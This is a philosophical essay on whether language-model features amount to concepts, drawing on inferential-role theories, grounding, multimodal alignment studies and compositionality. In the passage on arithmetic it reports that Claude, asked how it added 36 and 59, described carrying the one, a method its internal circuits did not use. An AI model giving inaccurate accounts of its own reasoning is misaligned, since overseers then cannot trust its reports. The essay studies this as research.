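Christopher Peacocke tried to say exactly which inferences a concept requires. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he identifies each concept by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be able to do in order to have it. The simplest case is conjunction, the concept that the word "and" expresses. According to Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, Peacocke's condition is that a thinker has this concept, $C$, if he or she finds inferences of the following forms primitively compelling, and does so because of their form:

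$$\frac{p \qquad q}{p\;C\;q} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{p} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{q}$$

An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, hasn't derived it from other premises or principles, and doesn't need to check it against anything else. For example, someone who accepts that it is cold and windy needs no further argument to conclude that it is cold.

The condition also determines what the concept contributes to the truth of a thought. Peacocke's rule is that $C$ stands for whatever makes these inferences lead only from truths to truths. The first form does so only if "$p\;C\;q$" is true when $p$ and $q$ are both true. The second requires it to be false whenever $p$ is false, and the third requires it to be false whenever $q$ is false. Together, these requirements fix the truth value of "$p\;C\;q$" for all four combinations of truth and falsehood, giving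 the usual truth table for "and".

A network could meet a version of this condition if a unit for conjunction caused these transitions for any $p$ and $q$, including sentences the model couldn't have memorised. Replacing it with a unit for "or" should then stop the model from concluding $p$. It is less clear what would count as finding an inference compelling. Ludwig points out that Peacocke explains "primitively" but not "compelling". A strong disposition to make the transition would be enough for Block, but perhaps not for someone who thinks a reasoner must see *why* the conclusion follows.

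The Dallas experiment shows that Claude reasons with its Texas features, but not that the features support the inferences that, by Peacocke's standard, make something a concept of Texas. Plenty of people have that concept without knowing the state's capital, so no plausible possession condition for it mentions Austin. The link between "small" and "large" is a better candidate for a possession condition, since someone who saw no conflict in calling a mouse both small and large for a mouse would hardly have grasped either concept. But Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude could name the opposite, not whether it treated the two as incompatible.

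### Which inferences count?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that inferential accounts face a dilemma. If every inference a thinker draws with a concept helps determine which concept it is, two people who disagree about anything to do with Texas have different concepts of Texas. They couldn't really be disagreeing about Texas, and nobody could change their mind about it and keep the same concept. If only some inferences count, there must be a principled way to pick them out. That would mean distinguishing statements that are true by definition from statements of fact, and W. V. Quine had persuaded many philosophers that no such distinction exists.

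Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, questions whether having a concept requires making particular inferences. Someone with the concept of a dog can usually infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but obviously doesn't need that inference to have the concept. Inferring that dogs are animals is a more plausible requirement, but in an example from Hilary Putnam, people who discover that dogs are Martian robots reject this inference and still have the concept. Fodor suspects that "dog" requires only trivial inferences, if any. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) likewise argues that Peacocke's distinction between essential inferences and those that rest on factual beliefs is dubious, and that his account is circular.

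The dilemma is especially pressing for neural networks because training changes a model's weights at every step, and so presumably changes some of its inferences. If every inference helped determine its concepts, a language model would have new concepts after each step and would share none with its successor, let alone with its users.

One solution is to follow Brandom and define a concept by the inferences that are correct, regardless of who draws them. Two people who disagree about Texas can then share the concept because the same standards apply to both, even though one of them fails to meet them. This explanation extends to a model only if those standards apply to it too.

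Another way is to require only that people's concepts be similar, not identical, as Block was willing to do. Their concepts of Texas would then overlap enough for them to understand each other. Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity presupposes identical concepts, because to say that two people draw similar inferences about Texas, one must already know which of their other concepts match.

The dilemma isn't fatal in every case, because it is hard to imagine someone who has the concept of conjunction but rejects all three forms of inference. One could still ask for a modest set of inferences about Texas: that it is a place, that nobody can be in Texas and California at once, and that whatever is in Dallas is in Texas. A thinker might reject any one of these for some strange reason and keep the concept. But if a unit supported none of them, there would be little reason to say that it represented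 Texas rather than just the word.

### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

A model may state the right inferences without drawing them. GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then identified them as not rhyming. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

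They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A keystone can serve as a short exam because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes this exam without understanding the concept, meaning that its interpretation $f$ satisfies $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$ but $f \neq f^*$.

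The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example that met certain constraints and at editing one. For classifying examples, the paper gives a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, which means that about 28 per cent of the classifications were wrong.

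A model might misunderstand a concept consistently, like a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and later asked the same models to classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. When models graded answers to questions they had written themselves, o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, so being consistent about examples didn't guarantee consistency elsewhere.

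These results matter for inferentialists because a definition should license classifications. If a model defines a slant rhyme as an imperfect rhyme but doesn't apply this to a pair of words, its definition resembles the parrot's "That's red".

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't test any people. It also says that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but it mistakenly halves all three rates, when the paper doubled only the one for classification. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of the first objection. When they also required models to classify some examples correctly before crediting them with the concept, performance on further examples improved only modestly. But they didn't measure how people would do, and give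 only examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) offers a rough human comparison from a different task, in which people and models stated the rules behind puzzles made of coloured grids. About 5 per cent of the human rules were correct but missed the intended idea, compared with 17 per cent of the models' rules. People therefore also reach right answers through the wrong concept, but less often than models do.

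Rathkopf (2026) warns in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* against two mistakes that bear on all such tests. One is to overlook side factors that stop a competent model from performing well. Rhymes and haikus, for example, depend on sounds, but a language model receives tokens. This might excuse some failures with poetry, but it wouldn't explain failures with game theory. The other mistake is to dismiss a method as incompetent because people don't use it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 showed one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. This is a good way to add, but when asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the one, which also works but isn't what it had done.

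Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in some other way. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a similar proposal about models that explain flawlessly how to compare decimals but can't do it reliably. If that is right, the word "addition" may be linked to two largely separate sets of features. One could look for a slant-rhyme feature that is active when a model defines the term, and check whether it is also active, and affects the answer, when the model judges whether two words are a slant rhyme. A feature that met both conditions would be a much better candidate for a concept.

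The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the closest results for newer models come from different tests. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's circumstances, and scored how well they understood each situation and how well they reasoned about what it allowed the person to do. All 15 did worse at the reasoning, by 24 per cent on average. The drop was 5 per cent for GPT-6.1-sol and 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strong models could put things in order from comparisons such as "A is taller than B", but only up to a certain complexity. The gap between knowing something and using it seems to shrink as models improve, although neither test required models to define a concept first.

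### From a description to a concept

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, published in PNAS. They tested the reverse of definition, giving models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asking for the word. LLaMA3-70B, an open model, gave exactly the right word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. It was less accurate when the words in a description were scrambled, so it wasn't just picking up on keywords.

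To test whether the model was just looking up answers, Xu and colleagues included a false example that paired the description they were asking about with a random word or letter. When this was the only example, the model copied it. As they added correct examples for *other* concepts, the model increasingly ignored the false one and gave the right word. This is closer to inference than to lookup, since examples that never mentioned the moon helped the model answer "moon".

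These findings are compatible with potemkins. Getting from a description to a word is an inference, but it stays within language and doesn't require the model to judge whether a particular poem is a haiku. A model could do this very well and still fail to apply the concept. But the study makes it hard to maintain that definitions are empty formulas for these models, because the models can also reason from them.

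Xu and colleagues' measurements of the models' internal activity also bear on the holism dispute. For each model, they recorded how similar its representations of many things were to each other, which gives a kind of map of its concepts. LLaMA3-70B's map after 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with its map after 120, so the relations among its concepts were stable across contexts. The more accurate models they tested also had more similar maps. This gives some support to the idea that thinkers with different beliefs can have similar concepts. But the researchers used the same list of things for every model, so they had already decided which representation in one model corresponded to which in another. Fodor and Lepore asked what makes such a matching correct.

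## Eyes in text drawings and the need for senses

A model could learn every inference about Texas from text. Concept empiricists, who hold that concepts derive from perception, movement and feeling, would say that this isn't enough to have the concept of Texas. On the strictest version of their view, having the concept of an eye partly means having sensory representations of eyes, which reading cannot replace.

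Language models are a good test of this view because they can do surprising things with the appearance of objects they have only read about. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar describe a feature that responds to eyes both in prose and in drawings made of text.

### A face made of characters

Two common ways to draw a face in text are ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, perhaps with an @ for each eye. SVG is a code for drawings, in which one line might specify a black circle 35 units from the left edge and 40 from the top. Either way, a language model receives a sequence of tokens, not the picture a person would see.

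Tarng and his colleagues had Claude generate smiling faces of both kinds, removed any labels, and looked at which features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature responded to the eyes in both faces and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all the inputs were text, so "cross-modal" applies only loosely, as it did to CLIP's Spider-Man neuron.

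The feature doesn't respond to an @ by itself. In ASCII art, it responds once a few characters have formed the top of a head, and in SVG it needs only a circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the response disappeared, presumably because the model processes text in order and can't use what comes later. In the SVG version, the missing response may even have been correct, because SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones and a yellow face would hide any eyes that came before it in the code.

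A dog that a person had drawn in SVG is a clearer example. Its nose came before its eyes in the code, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The nose and eyes presumably don't overlap, so the picture would have looked the same in either order, and someone looking at it would have recognised the nose both times.

Some of the model's mistakes are more like human ones. In another drawing of a dog, the researchers moved the curves that formed the mouth and tail away from the eyes. A mouth feature then responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. They compare this to seeing faces in clouds. The collar looks rather like a mouth, but it was also close to the eyes in the code, and the researchers don't know which of these mattered.

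They also gave a version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face, asked it for a similar one, and steered the model while it drew. The mouth in the code is a curve with both ends 60 units from the top and a middle that bends down towards 80. When they pushed a "say smile" feature below zero, the model drew a frown, and at an intermediate setting it drew a straight mouth. Steering with a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features by looking for activity on ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, so features linked to words also influenced which way a line curved.

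The drawings don't establish that the model knows what a smile looks like. Code for smiling and frowning faces is common online, often near the words "smile" and "frown", so the model might have learned which numbers go with which words without any general grasp of shape. Steering also worked better with features that promote a word in the output than with features that respond to it in the input, so the unit that recognises a smile may not be the one that draws it. The researchers leave open whether the model forms any internal picture before it draws, and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

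### Adding vision to a language model

In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise by eye objects known by touch. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, recount that neuroscientists answered the question in 2011. People could not do this just after surgery had restored their sight, but they learned to within days.

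Schwettmann and colleagues studied a machine version of the case. They connected BEIT, an image network trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained without images, using a single linear layer. This layer multiplied BEIT's vectors by a table of weights to produce vectors that GPT-J could take as input. They trained the layer on captioned images and left GPT-J unchanged. The combined system could then write captions.

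GPT-J itself, rather the linear layer that fed it, translated pictures into words. The words closest to the layer's output fitted the image no better than the words closest to random vectors. Inside GPT-J, some neurons responded to particular things in images and made related words more likely. One neuron responded to horses and promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off the 6,400 neurons that contributed most to a caption's first noun, about 1.4 per cent of the total, lowered that noun's probability by 80 per cent on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

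GPT-J had learned from text alone, so what it had learned about horses must have been similar enough in structure to BEIT's representations for a very simple map to connect them. But the map was trained on captions, so GPT-J is like Molyneux's newly sighted person after some days of practice rather than at first sight.

### How early do pictures and words meet?

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a similar set-up to find out where in a language model image representations come to resemble those of text. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and again trained only a linear layer between them. Since Gemma didn't change, they could analyse it with sparse autoencoders trained on its responses to text. If an autoencoder can use a few of the features it learned from text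 to reconstruct the activity an image causes, the model is representing the image in much the same way as text.

The autoencoders reconstructed this activity poorly in the early layers. Both the error and the number of active features fell until around layer 18 of 26. By that layer, another model was much more likely to judge that the labels of the strongest features matched something in the image.

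Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a very different conclusion about Gemma 3 4B. They took the model's activity for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until the activity it caused at that layer pointed in nearly the same direction as this difference, and asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

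At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and 70 per cent of the seasons when given a hint about the category, such as "What animal is in the image?". A guess among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Images for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. Some images contained written words instead of a picture of the thing, and the researchers didn't count how many. A legible word shows that the model connects writing in images with text, but not that it connects the word with the thing's appearance.

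These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods test different things. Venhoff and colleagues measured whether ordinary images cause activity that text features describe well. Wybitul and colleagues tested whether *any* image could be found that matches a word closely enough for another model to recognise it. An early layer might represent most photographs in ways that text features describe poorly and still contain a direction along which a suitable picture of a cat lines up with the word "cat". Failing to find such an image is weak evidence that none exists, since the search may have gone wrong. For example, recognisability fell sharply in Gemma 3's middle layers, but not in those of InternVL 3, another model that takes images.

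Wybitul and colleagues also tried ordinary photographs. In the early and late layers, the word "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges. This is a much easier test than Venhoff and colleagues' because it only requires the right photographs to be closer than the wrong ones. In some middle layers, the words "apple" and "orange" were both closer to random noise than to any photograph of fruit.

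The models differ too. The language model in the 2025 experiment never adapted to images, whereas Gemma 3 learned to predict text that followed them. That training could have brought pictures and words together in earlier layers. Someone would have to apply both methods to the same model to settle the matter.

### Convergence without a connection

When a layer connects networks, there is always some doubt about how much of their agreement the layer created. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, concerns unconnected networks. According to the hypothesis, as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learned from images, text or sound. If it is right, a large enough text model would represent the world as a vision model does.

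The usual test takes a collection of images with captions. For each pair $i$, researchers find the $k$ images whose representations are closest to that image in a vision model, and the $k$ captions closest to that caption in a language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{\left|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)\right|}{k}$$

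If three of an image's ten nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption, the score is 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all image-caption pairs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and found that stronger language models were better aligned with vision models.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis with human judgements. It reports that the images people preferred for a caption were closer to a language model's representation of the caption than the images they rejected.

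Later tests have been less favourable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. A wider network inflates some measures of similarity even when nothing is shared, and a deeper one gives researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they went with the wrong images, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still placed the same things near each other, but at different distances.

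Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. For one pair of models, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on 15 million image-text pairs. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, the score between images and text stayed steady, as one would expect if the two kinds of model share broad categories and little else.

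Longer captions did not remove the difference, and the benefit of extra detail levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between image and text models was 83 to 92 per cent of that between two image models on a measure that reflects mostly broad differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that reflects the whole ordering of similarities.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer became better aligned as they improved at reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, general knowledge correlated with alignment at 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so it seems to depend on how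 well a caption describes the image. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with alignment. The best pairs of separately trained models had alignment scores above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which learned to match images with text, but well below the 0.5 that models of the same modality reached. However, Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 image-caption pairs, so their results don't resolve the objection about finer distinctions.

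Coarse agreement may be enough for sharing concepts. A mechanic and a painter could sort a thousand cars quite differently and both have the concept of a car. The differences belong to their conceptions. But these tests can't show why a language model's representations are about cars, because researchers supply the pairing of images with captions. The language models also learned from text written by people who could see, so the agreement shows how much of what people see ends up in what they write, not that a community of thinkers could have managed without eyes.

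### Reference without a camera

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knew no Chinese could learn it using only a Chinese dictionary. Each definition would only lead to more unfamiliar symbols. He called the problem of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem, and concluded that they need a connection to the world. Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that these models face much the same problem.

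Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by grounding. The two most relevant here are sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception and movement, and referential grounding, whatever makes a representation *about* something. They argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, and that some language models can solve it, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Such models can have the right causal and historical relations to the world, on theories of content like those that apply to CLIP's neurons. For example, if raters prefer true answers about horses, training will tend to keep internal states that help the model give such answers. On this view, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model with a camera could still fail to refer to anything if its states lacked the right history. They don't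 claim that reference is enough for understanding.

Functional theories can also give reason to doubt that a model trained only to predict text represents things in the world. Such a model succeeds whenever it predicts the right word, so one could argue that its states have the function of representing words, and that its eye feature represents talk of eyes. A medical chatbot might also receive nothing but text, yet it succeeds only if it diagnoses the patient correctly. Its states could therefore have the function of representing rashes, even though it has never seen one. By this argument, what a system represents depends on its task rather than on whether it has senses.

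Prediction can require more than the argument allows. Someone whose only job was to predict tomorrow's headlines would do well to keep track of the weather, wars and elections that the headlines report. Likewise, a model may need to represent eyes to predict words about eyes, and an animal whose organs evolved for survival and reproduction may need to represent flies.

A model might also borrow its concepts from people. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because they use the word "elm" as part of a community that includes experts. A text-only model uses the same words, and some of its users can see. But borrowing a concept from a community seems to require being willing to accept its corrections. A text predictor has no obvious counterpart to this willingness, but a chatbot that changes how it uses a word when users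 correct it might have one.

### Could there be thought without senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) addresses the more general sense-thought thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. If the thesis is true and language models lack senses, they don't think.

Chalmers's reply relies on the idea of a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to one, a man created floating in empty space with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers suggests a machine that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of such a machine without contradiction. He proposes that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless there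 is some reason the inference fails, so defenders of the thesis that thought requires senses have to find such a reason.

One candidate is strong concept empiricism, the view of Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz that *all* concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers accepts a weaker version, that some concepts do, such as the concept of red. The claim is much less plausible for the concept of two. Even if every human concept were sensory, it wouldn't follow that every possible thinker's concepts must be, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts that aren't.

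Thinking might also have a hidden essence. Perhaps scientists will discover that human thinking always involves some underlying state that requires senses, much as they discovered that water is H₂O. The arithmetical machine would then only be "schminking", doing something that resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that our concept of thinking isn't tied so closely to humans, and that schminking would be about as good as thinking.

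This is a good argument against the general thesis, at least for those who think that what they can conceive of is a guide to what is possible. It gives weaker support to the claim that a language model could have the concept of an eye. Chalmers grants that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about, and his best example is arithmetic, which seems to need senses least. The concept of an eye probably depends on the senses more than the concept of two does, but less than the concept of red. Someone who had never seen an eye could know that eyes come in pairs and let animals see, but what eyes look like is a large part of most people's conception of them.

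### Concepts as labels

In *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the senses a different role. He argues that a concept is a label in working memory, the system that holds a few things in mind while a person thinks about them. The label gives access to a separate store of information, which can include images, movements and feelings as well as facts.

Suppose someone wonders whether a chair will fit in her car. She uses her concepts of the chair and the car to picture their shapes, and imagines turning the chair until it goes through the door. She then puts the result back into words, concluding that the chair will fit. Shea calls a concept a plug-and-play device with a plug at each end. One plug connects to other concepts in a thought, and the other to specialised systems such as those for vision, movement and emotion.

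Evidence from brain damage gives some support to the idea that labels are separate from information. People with semantic dementia lose the information. When shown a cup, they may be unable to name it or say what it is for. People with semantic aphasia do badly on similar tests, but they improve with cues and on simpler tasks, which suggests that they still have the information and struggle to use it.

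Fisher's *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, applies this account to language models, using lavender as an example. A person deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine how it would look and the sound of bees around it. Fisher argues that a language model can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it can't do any of these things, and that it therefore fails the "plug-and-playability" test for having concepts. She adds that language models seem to have nothing like a long-term memory for facts about lavender and only produce likely sequences of words.

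The point about memory is the weaker of the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its Texas features as an intermediate step from "Dallas" to "Austin". Information that a model retrieves and uses this way is a kind of stored knowledge, even though it lies in the network's weights.

In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea accepts that current language models don't think in the hybrid way his book describes, but he doesn't accept that they must therefore lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined more or less narrowly. A narrow definition could require everything that supports human thinking, including working memory, control of attention and links to specialised systems. A broader one could require only that representations combine freely, which would let in young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But having concepts in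 this broader sense wouldn't by itself give a system the powers of inference that simulation gives people.

Shea also doubts that it is obvious which systems count as sensory. If a language model learns from text which colours resemble which, it may have a representation of colour space in which it could run simulations. The features for smiles raise a similar possibility, because they connect a word with a shape, which is roughly what Shea's plugs are supposed to do. But nobody has shown that the model can use the shape to work something out, as the woman with the chair does.

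### What a camera would add

Attaching a camera to a language model undermines the simplest objection, that the model has contact with the world only through words. Actual eyes and horses can then also activate its features for eyes and horses, and the system can sort things it has never read about. It may still make poor use of what it receives. Gemma 3, for example, said that a six-fingered hand had five fingers.

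It is harder to say whether adding a camera can turn a network's unit into a concept. Venhoff and colleagues connected Gemma 2 to an image encoder without changing Gemma 2's weights. If its feature for horses wasn't already a concept, the connection could have made it one only if being a concept depends on a unit's relations to things outside the network. Someone who thinks causal contact fixes content can accept this. A strict empiricist can't, because the feature has gained a new cause but still doesn't consist of anything visual. An empiricist should be more impressed by a model like Gemma 3, whose own weights changed as it learned from images.

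Chalmers separates three things that people associate with sensing: input from the environment, conscious experience, and representations that work like pictures. A camera provides input from the environment, and an image encoder may provide picture-like representations, but these experiments give no evidence about conscious experience. A camera doesn't provide movement or emotion. Shea suggests that a model connected to a robot's controls might count as using knowledge of movement, although he thinks it may also need a way to combine its different representations into a single representation of a situation.

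A further limitation of the models in these experiments is that information passes only from the image encoder to the language model. If someone types a question about lavender, the encoder plays no part in the answer, so the model can't use it to imagine the plant by the door. The model could still have learned something like visual imagery in its later layers. To find out, researchers could identify features that carry details of appearance when the model receives a photograph, switch them off, and ask questions about appearance in words alone. If the answers got worse, the model would be using what it had learned from images to think about things it wasn't being shown.

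## Combining concepts

A model that has features for red, blue, cubes and spheres must also track which colour goes with which shape. Otherwise it can't distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, since the same four features are active for both. Researchers call this the binding problem. The human brain faces it too, since mostly separate neurons respond to a picture and to the question a patient is answering about it. The problem bears on whether features are concepts because concepts are supposed to be parts of thoughts, and different thoughts can have the same parts.

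### Adding and multiplying vectors

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors for everything in it. With $\mathbf{r}$, $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ for red, blue, cube and sphere, the two scenes come out as

$$\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s}$$

These totals are equal whatever the vectors are, so no later layer can recover the difference.

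One solution is to multiply each colour's vector by its shape's vector before adding. The outer product $\mathbf{r}\mathbf{c}^{\top}$ is a table containing every entry of $\mathbf{r}$ times every entry of $\mathbf{c}$. If red and cube are both $(1,0)$, and blue and sphere are both $(0,1)$, the two scenes become

$$\mathbf{r}\mathbf{c}^{\top}+\mathbf{b}\mathbf{s}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{b}\mathbf{c}^{\top}+\mathbf{r}\mathbf{s}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

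The network can now look up the colour of the cube by multiplying the table by the cube vector. The first table gives $(1,0)$, which is red, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is blue.

The cube is on top in both scenes, so only the colours need binding. To represent a blue sphere on a red cube as well, the network would have to bind each object to its position. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed a general scheme for this, which multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role, such as being on top or being the subject of a sentence.

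Multiplication takes up a lot of space, because two lists of a thousand numbers make a table of a million. A network could instead have a separate unit for each combination, but then learning about red cubes would teach it nothing about red pyramids. It could also add a tag, $\mathbf{t}_1$, to the colour and shape vectors of one object and a different tag, $\mathbf{t}_2$, to those of the other. Tags work only if the network keeps the tagged vectors separate, because adding them all together again gives the same total for both scenes. A language model can keep them separate because it has an activation vector for each token, but CLIP has to compress the whole image into one embedding.

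### The Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans made recombination a condition on having thoughts at all. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must have "the conceptual resources" to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. They must also be able to think that *b* is F, for every object *b* they can think about. Someone with concepts of three objects and four properties can therefore think all twelve thoughts that ascribe one of the properties to one of the objects.

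Evans's reason concerns what it takes to understand a thought, and Lievers sets it out in detail in *The Structure of Thoughts*. To know what it would be for the bridge to be orange, one has to know which object the bridge is and what it is for an object to be orange. These are two separate pieces of knowledge. Someone who knows what it is for an object to be orange, and also knows which object the ferry is, has everything needed to think that the ferry is orange. If a person could think this about the bridge but not about the ferry, we should doubt that they had the concept of orange.

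Evans held the demanding view that knowing which object something is means knowing, at the most basic level, what distinguishes it from all others. Peacocke objected that this view relies on a questionable theory of identity. He derived the constraint from his own theory, on which having a concept means knowing what it is for something to be what the concept refers to. A thinker who knows this for F and for *b*, and understands how the two combine, knows what it would be for *b* to be F. Lievers replied that this account is too abstract to capture how closely our basic thoughts depend on perception.

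*The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's version of the constraint and defends a weaker version that requires only a reasonable range of recombinations. Evans himself made an exception for properties that don't suit the object, so his version doesn't require anyone to be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp rejects that exception. "Caesar is a prime number" implies, for example, that Caesar is a number, and people use such implications when they interpret absurd sentences as metaphors. But in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp requires less than Evans in another respect. A thinker must be able to entertain many of the possible recombinations, but not all, and must be able to do so without being confronted with what they represent. An animal that could represent a leopard in a tree only while looking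 at one would not qualify. Quilty-Dunn objects to the second requirement, arguing that concepts are just representations of a certain sort and that having them requires no particular mental abilities.

I think Camp's version is the most useful for judging a neural network. It explains that recombination is valuable because it lets a thinker consider situations it has never met, and it doesn't rule out concepts because of a single gap. Language models easily meet the condition about absent things, since they can discuss leopards when none are nearby.

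All these versions apply to the whole range of thoughts a thinker can have, so no single unit can satisfy them. Even a highly selective response to the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show whether the model can think that the bridge is orange, closed or longer than the ferry. Researchers can find out whether the model uses the same unit in different combinations, and whether the unit contributes the same thing to each. The Dallas experiment provides a little evidence of such reuse, since California features taken from one prompt worked properly with the capital-naming features in another.

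### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from similar observations that neural networks are a poor theory of the mind (*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, 1988). Anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary", which they called systematicity. Evans considered recombination part of what it means to think, while Fodor and Pylyshyn considered it a fact about minds that a theory should explain.

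If thinking consists of manipulating symbols, systematicity is easy to explain. Suppose the thought that Mary loves John contains a symbol for Mary, one for John and one for loving, arranged in a certain structure. A system that can build this thought already has all it needs to build the thought that John loves Mary. In a neural network, nothing guarantees that the states for the two thoughts share any parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) acknowledge in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that someone could design a symbolic system that allowed only one of the two thoughts. But this would take an additional rule, which systematicity does not require.

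They give the example of a language with only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could store these as an unstructured list and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker of the language has all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, for instance by implementing a symbolic system, but they doubted that its being a network could explain why it did. So no test of behaviour can meet their challenge by itself.

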